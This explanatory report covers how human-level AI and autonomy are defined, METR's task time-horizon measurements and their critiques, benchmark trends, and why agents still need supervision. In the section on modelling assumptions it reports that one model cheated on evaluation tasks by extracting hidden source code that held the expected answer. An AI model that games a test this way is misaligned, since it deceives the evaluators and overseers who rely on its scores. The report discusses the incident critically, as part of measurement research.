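# Are human-level AI and full autonomy near, and what slows their integration?

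## What would count as human-level AI and as full autonomy?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, meaning the writing, analysis, planning and problem-solving that a person can do at a desk. Full autonomy, a different property, means that a system does a whole job or task under ordinary conditions without a person approving its steps, watching it or rescuing it. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI before the end of 2030, while many researchers expect it decades later. Part of that disagreement is about definitions, because forecasters may use "AGI" to mean anything from a system as capable as a competent office worker to one as capable as Einstein.

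### Basic terms

The systems at issue are general-purpose, meaning that one model can write text, produce computer code and analyse images. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a model. It is a large network of simple computing units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. In pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

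Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or do a task. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity that chips and data centres supply. Developers have recently improved results considerably by using more compute for inference, so that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much its user will pay per answer, which is why several definitions of human-level AI include a price.

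A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. An AI agent is a model surrounded by software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, and pursue a goal over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. They also call AI capabilities "jagged" because in February 2026 the leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture. An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, which even a system fully capable of a task may not do.

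### Rival definitions of human-level AI

Early proposals were practical tests. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes two. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" based on the jobs people hold. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes like anyone else and earn a degree. No test won general acceptance, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI under-defined, according to an interviewer in CMSWire.

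Current definitions differ mainly in which humans they use as the standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Even to count as minimal AGI, a system must pass on all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point.

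Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that Legg's appeal to typical human performance changes the standard the two had publicly discussed a year earlier. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that a standard almost nobody could meet should not be called "human-level". Both objections have some merit. An average-person standard fits the ordinary meaning of the term, but someone who predicted that AI would meet a higher standard cannot then count meeting the lower one as success.

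*A Definition of AGI* sets a standard a little above Legg's minimum, requiring the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological account that divides human intelligence into broad abilities and narrower skills. Because the standard includes versatility, exceptional ability in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

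The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records, compares AI with good professionals. Under the panel's definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Its inference may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard stays at its 2025 level, so professionals' later improvements with AI's help do not raise it.

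The word "every" makes this definition strict, because a single occupation can delay the date. But the system may still be unable to do up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so people could still be working in all of them when LEAP's AGI arrives. The forecast is also slightly indirect, because the panel predicts the year in which most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. A footnote to the same publication sets a higher standard over a vaguer range of tasks, requiring AI to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

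Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, measures AGI against the best human minds. In February 2026, he described it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). This includes the highest creativity, according to an interview in Big Technology. Solving a conjecture would not be enough, because people also invent conjectures. To pass Hassabis's "Einstein test", a system that had learned only what was known in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity.

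Two milestones from surveys of AI researchers also include physical work. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked most of them about one of the two. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labour" arrives when the same is true of every occupation. For both milestones, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

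The surveyed researchers put full automation of labour about 70 years after the task milestone, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but they suspect the framing of the questions. People who answered the occupation question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. A survey date for human-level AI is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question asked.

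The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones closer to the AI companies' own research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the narrower milestone, but it matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does AI research faster. A system that excelled at AI research and little else might soon help build one that met the broader definitions.

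A stricter definition does not always come with a later predicted date. According to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), in the second half of 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, whereas in the spring the median LEAP expert had said 2050, assuming it comes this century.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Engineers were grading automation long before capable language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today is for cars and comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5.

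At Levels 1 and 2, the car steers, controls its speed or does both, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the rest. A Level 3 system does all the driving while it is switched on, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready, because the car brings itself to a safe stop if something breaks or it is about to leave the conditions it was built for. Those conditions, called its operational design domain, may include road types, weather, speed, lighting and a map boundary. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could, though it too may have to pull over and wait out a blizzard.

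Level 4 means little unless the conditions in which the vehicle operates are also specified. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep anything unexpected off their route. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

Level 4 also permits more human help than the word "driverless" suggests. In one of the standard's examples, a car meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way round, so a person at a remote desk sends it a new path to follow. The car still counts as Level 4 because the person guided it but did not steer. It would not be fully autonomous in the stricter sense, because it needed a person's help.

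*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software agents by the role left to the user. Its example is a single agent, with the same model and tools throughout, handling a request for help understanding generative AI's effect on the American economy.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and carries out the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
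- Level 2, collaborator: the two draw up a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential step.
- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers the finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

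The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, and the agent's ability stays the same from one level to the next. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, ties autonomy more closely to capability. It proposes a separate autonomy scale, on which higher levels become available as AI grows more capable. The two views can be reconciled, because ability limits how much supervision a developer can remove before the work suffers, and the developer decides how much to remove within that limit. Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy is consistent with this. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If the agent misses a set success rate, the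 evaluator allows approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration until it succeeds. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to do the work, which may be much less than its owner requires.

Claims about full autonomy need to specify a task, for the same reason. *Defining AI Agents*, a review published in September 2026, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues accept that even a modest agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task, so the judgement makes sense only for broader tasks.

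### Possible, permitted, relied upon

Discussions of when AI will "arrive" conflate three dates, which usually come in the following order. The first is when a system can do the work. Grace and colleagues define this for single tasks, calling a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. The second is when regulators, employers, insurers and customers permit and trust the system to do the work. The third is when most of the economy relies on it. Integration, meaning AI as a routine part of how organisations and people work, belongs to this third stage, and a product can be on sale for years before it happens.

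The two survey milestones of Grace and colleagues concern only what is possible. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires the system to be commercially available. A model that a laboratory kept for its own use would not count, however capable it was, and a ban on selling it would delay AGI under LEAP's definition without any change in the technology. SAE International describes its driving levels as technical, not legal, so a car can be Level 4 even where the law bars it from the road. The standard adds that a manufacturer may restrict where a car drives for business reasons, such as managing its risk, so a small service area is weak evidence of what the car can do.

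People may never allow a machine to do some of the things it is able to do. A machine might weigh evidence better than any jury, for example, and still never be allowed to serve on one. People can also rely on machines too early, because they tend to accept the output of automated systems without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias.

### One model against the definitions

The leading models at the end of 2026 can fairly be described as able to prove new theorems but still needing a person to check their office work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80%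 success on software tasks, which means it fails about one in five tasks of that length. If a job consisted of five such tasks and the failures were independent, the model would get the whole job right only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Newer models do better and office work is not software, but because failures accumulate over a long job, a model that usually succeeds at each task may still need a supervisor.

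| Definition | Human yardstick | Work it must cover | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | The range of human cognitive abilities | No, if any broad ability falls short |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times human cost | No |
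| Full cognitive range (Hassabis) | The greatest scientists and artists | Everything the human mind can do | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers, on quality and price | Every task, including physical ones | No |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers, on quality and price | Every occupation | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best AI researchers | AI research | The description does not settle it |
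| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts | Virtually all tasks | No |

The closest case is minimal AGI. Needing a checker does not by itself disqualify the model, because ordinary office workers also make mistakes and employers check their work. The model fails if it gets wrong things that most people find easy, and Legg's months of adversarial testing are meant to find such errors.

Even proving the theorems does not meet Hassabis's definition, because the model must also come up with conjectures worth proving. In another interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis asks for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks, and the model's office work is too uneven to meet that standard. The model does pass narrower tests, such as winning the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates and one of the 39 individual tasks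 in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

A model's autonomy depends on where it works. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify every step, so the owner can leave the model alone overnight and accept whatever passes. That is close to the observer level on Feng and colleagues' scale. No program can certify that a contract summary includes everything important, so in an office the same model works under an approver or a consultant. A firm could depend on it for years before letting it send anything out unread.

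## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

Since 2023, the length of software tasks that the best AI agents can finish has doubled roughly every four months, as measured on tasks that a program can grade. Scores on the hardest tier of one mathematics benchmark rose from near zero to near perfect in little over a year, and in 2026 AI began to settle famous open problems. Progress is harder to measure on work that no program can grade, and the same models still fall short of people on the few such tasks that researchers have tested.

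### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 70% on a test means little to someone who does not know how hard the test was. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and set its success rate at 50%.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. About four people usually try each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*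 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have times estimated this way.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six separate runs at every task, with software tools and a limit on how much text it may process. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and staff examine suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length, t:

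ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds by e^(−β). At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is ln 4, about 1.39.

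For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 50% estimate was about 17 hours (1,020 minutes), against the 186 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix the slope:

β = ln 4 / log₂(1,020 / 186) ≈ 1.39 / 2.46 ≈ 0.56

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts this model's odds of success by about 43%. On the curve, its chance of success is 91% for a one-hour task and 65% for an eight-hour one.

The same curve can be extended to 99% reliability, which an employer might want before leaving an agent alone. The odds are then 99 to 1, and their natural log, the left side of the equation, is about 4.6. Dividing that by the slope gives a task length roughly eight halvings below 17 hours, or between three and four minutes.

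That figure only illustrates how much the horizon shrinks when more reliability is required, and nobody has measured the true value. METR publishes no 99% horizon because the estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin it. If the scoring program wrongly failed one correct solution in fifty, no model could reach 99% at any task length. The shape of METR's curve is also doubtful for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, whereas METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with every doubling of task length. If a model's success rate hardly changes across that range, a tiny error in the rate could move the 99% horizon from three minutes to thirty. Even the 80% horizons are disputed. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that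 they are wrong by about a factor of ten, and a statistician who works with METR accepted the method behind that calculation.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can run alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a model with a 17-hour horizon may need only a few hours for a task that would take a person 17 hours.

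A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each run were independent. Running a model again after it fails therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests. But a user who has learned which tasks a model can do may be able to rely on it for those tasks even when they are much longer than its 80% horizon.

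### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that multiplies it by 3.3 each year. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, a little over four months, which multiplies the horizon by about seven each year. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 48 hours at the faster one.

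| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of the faster growth comes from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But growth has sped up since 2024 on both sets, so the new tasks don't fully explain it. The 89-day figure is the least certain in the table because it rests on the fewest models and METR gives no margin of error for it.

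Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, uses a revised set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. A forty-hour week is a little more than one doubling above the 17 hours METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, four months after METR published that estimate, so the two results roughly fit the trend, although they come from different tasks.

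For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR did not try an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the first half of an S looks exponential anyway. Moss argues that the data are not enough to distinguish between the candidate curves. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimates progress inside Anthropic at about twice its historical pace, so the trend could also steepen.

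METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If the illustrative 99% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview grew at the post-2023 rate, it would reach an eight-hour day in about two and a half years, near the end of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there in mid-2030. The starting point is too uncertain to treat these dates as forecasts, but they show that models can be far from reliable on long tasks today and still become reliable within the decade if the trend holds.

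### Why the rate is firmer than the level

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the version 1.1 tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 17 hours. These measurements are unreliable because version 1.1 has too few tasks that the best models still fail. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them.

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Because only five tasks were left that it never solved, one or two lucky runs can change the estimate a lot. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 had already pointed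 out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most that year. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train a model towards them without intending to.

The human times are another weak point. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who did them were a small, unrepresentative group. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the testers are unfamiliar with each project, as a new hire or freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project would be faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. It also finds that counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

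Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fitting mistake and reports that correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The scoring of cheating made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such runs as failures, which put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes would have put it above 270 hours. The first figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the second counts work the model did not do.

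One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), accepts that many people overstate its precision but stands by the core results. That is reasonable, because most of these errors affect the level of the curve much more than its slope. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Errors in the level also matter less when growth is fast. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, misestimating it by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by only about five months. Even the full interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans only about sixteen months of progress.

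If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, its chart would understate the rate of growth. The recorded times for those tasks would be too short, so the newest models' time horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

A more basic problem is that equal increases in time horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability. Because difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models of the GPT-4 era made the easier jump. But when Nguyen and Fithian scored each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is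 therefore a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where its hours are hard to take literally.

Hours may stop being a useful unit for very long tasks. METR counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a software project that would take one person a month splits fairly well, and one that would take years nearly always does. If big projects are mostly bundles of smaller tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, with some acting as managers. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

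### Evidence from other tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch uses item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is from the pattern of results. The index covers a broader range of abilities than METR's tasks, but its points have no everyday meaning, so a score can't show that one model is "twice as capable" as another. Since early 2024, the best scores have risen about twice as fast as before.

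Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of test. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before models were trained to reason step by step, so it could have missed a real change.

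AI capabilities have grown fastest in mathematics. When Epoch AI opened Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath problem set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles (Latent.Space, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Epoch AI has since declared Tier 4 saturated.

Steady growth can produce a jump from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months without any acceleration. Under an S-shaped curve like METR's, a model far below the level of a test fails nearly every problem, and one far above it solves nearly every problem. If the problems are of similar difficulty, steadily improving models move from failing most of them to solving most of them quickly. The result shows how far the models have come, but the test can't measure how much further they have gone since, because the score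 is already close to the maximum.

Open problems have no such ceiling, and no model can have memorised the answers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was resolved in November 2026 by a proof found with AI. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that same month. This statement about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s.

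Djbinder found no evidence that AI's success comes from quick searches for counterexamples, which would need less insight than building proofs. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

### From checkable tasks to other work

AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a proof checker or software tests can supply millions of rewards cheaply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction.

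Fast growth on checkable tasks is strong evidence about any work that someone can specify exactly and test automatically, and some of that work is very large. Cotra noted that by early 2026, agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months, when the best model's measured time horizon was about 12 hours. These projects had exact specifications, which made them easier than their length suggests.

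Evidence that the growth extends to other subjects is weaker than it first appears. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, all doubling every two to six months, but a computer can mark the answers in all three. Nguyen and Fithian recount that on video-understanding tasks, METR found the time people needed to be a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks in April 2026. Where task length does not predict success, a time horizon has no clear meaning, so nobody can apply the software trend to those tasks by scaling the hours.

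METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and a critic of predictions of rapid AI-driven change, was unsurprised, according to Newsroom America. Because these results come from a single date, repeated testing is needed to show how quickly models are improving at such tasks, if at all.

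The closest available estimate of a growth rate for ordinary work comes from AI companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The projected horizon at 80% success for the best models in September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

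Part of that gap comes from the method. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, while METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, fifteen times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Real requests also include some that no one could fulfil, because a file is missing or the idea does not work. If one request in five were like that, no model could succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length, and even a very capable model would have a very short 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the two companies' own. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend.

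Even so, a large gap probably remains. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole product than when automatic tests score it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, late 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

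## What still stops AI agents from doing a whole job unsupervised?

In November 2026, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on about four in ten freelance projects, up from one in forty a year earlier. Each project came with a written brief and all the files it needed. Most jobs also require people to work out what is wanted, learn how an organisation operates and notice their own mistakes. Agents are still poor judges of their own work, so companies that use them usually have a person check the results.

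### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will finish correctly 90% of the time. To finish correctly 99% of the time, it can make only one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

Better checking can help as much as a better model. If an agent makes a mistake at a fraction q of steps, catches a share c of those mistakes and redoes those steps, the chance that a step ends with an uncaught mistake is about q(1 − c). The chance of finishing a 100-step job is then about (1 − q(1 − c))¹⁰⁰.

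| Share of mistakes caught | Job success at 99% per step | Job success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
| Half | 61% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 99% |

The table assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but METR's repeated runs suggest this is often untrue. If half of the 99% agent's mistakes came at steps it can never get right, it would finish only 61% of jobs alone, even if it caught every mistake. In the other 39%, it could stop and ask for help, which is much safer than handing over faulty work but is not full autonomy.

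Mistakes are also less serious in real jobs than in this calculation, because many do little harm and someone can repair others later. Finding out how much errors accumulate in practice therefore requires tests on real work.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 paid projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

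The best rate rose from 2.5% at the launch in late 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 21.25%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for the previous version.

Those successes may have cost more than the freelancers' work. In the July tests, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had used the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the freelancers charged about $630 on average. A higher success rate would lower that cost because the client would pay for fewer failures.

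The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for a project. If accumulated errors were the main problem, agents would have done worst on the longest projects. Human hours are a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes, since a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. But the result suggests that the kind of work matters more than its length. In July, agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

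OpenAI's GDPval covers a broader range of professional tasks and has experts judge the work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, runs its own variant, on which Fable 5 ranked first in June with an Elo rating of 1932. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't show how often an employer could use the work without changes. Scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, are easier to interpret. OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% by November.

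Even a perfect score on RLI or GDPval would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but not to show that AI can automate a whole profession. The RLI leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients and those whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, though a freelancer who could do neither would struggle to stay in business.

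### Code that a maintainer would accept

Software agents have a large advantage over other agents because they can test their own work. But code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR had maintainers of open-source projects review changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

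Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June, with grading criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks, whose model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted score for quality. Fable 5.2 had the best score in November, 49.1%. Because of the weighting, this score is not the percentage of its changes that maintainers would merge.

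Gemini 4 Argon's results depend heavily on the standard used. It scores 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of long software tasks, and 26% on FrontierCode 2.0. The larger tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 also widened the gap between Argon and Opus 5.5 to 19 points, from about seven on version 1.1, where Argon scored 47.5%. Cognition says that models struggle to infer what the user intends, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in.

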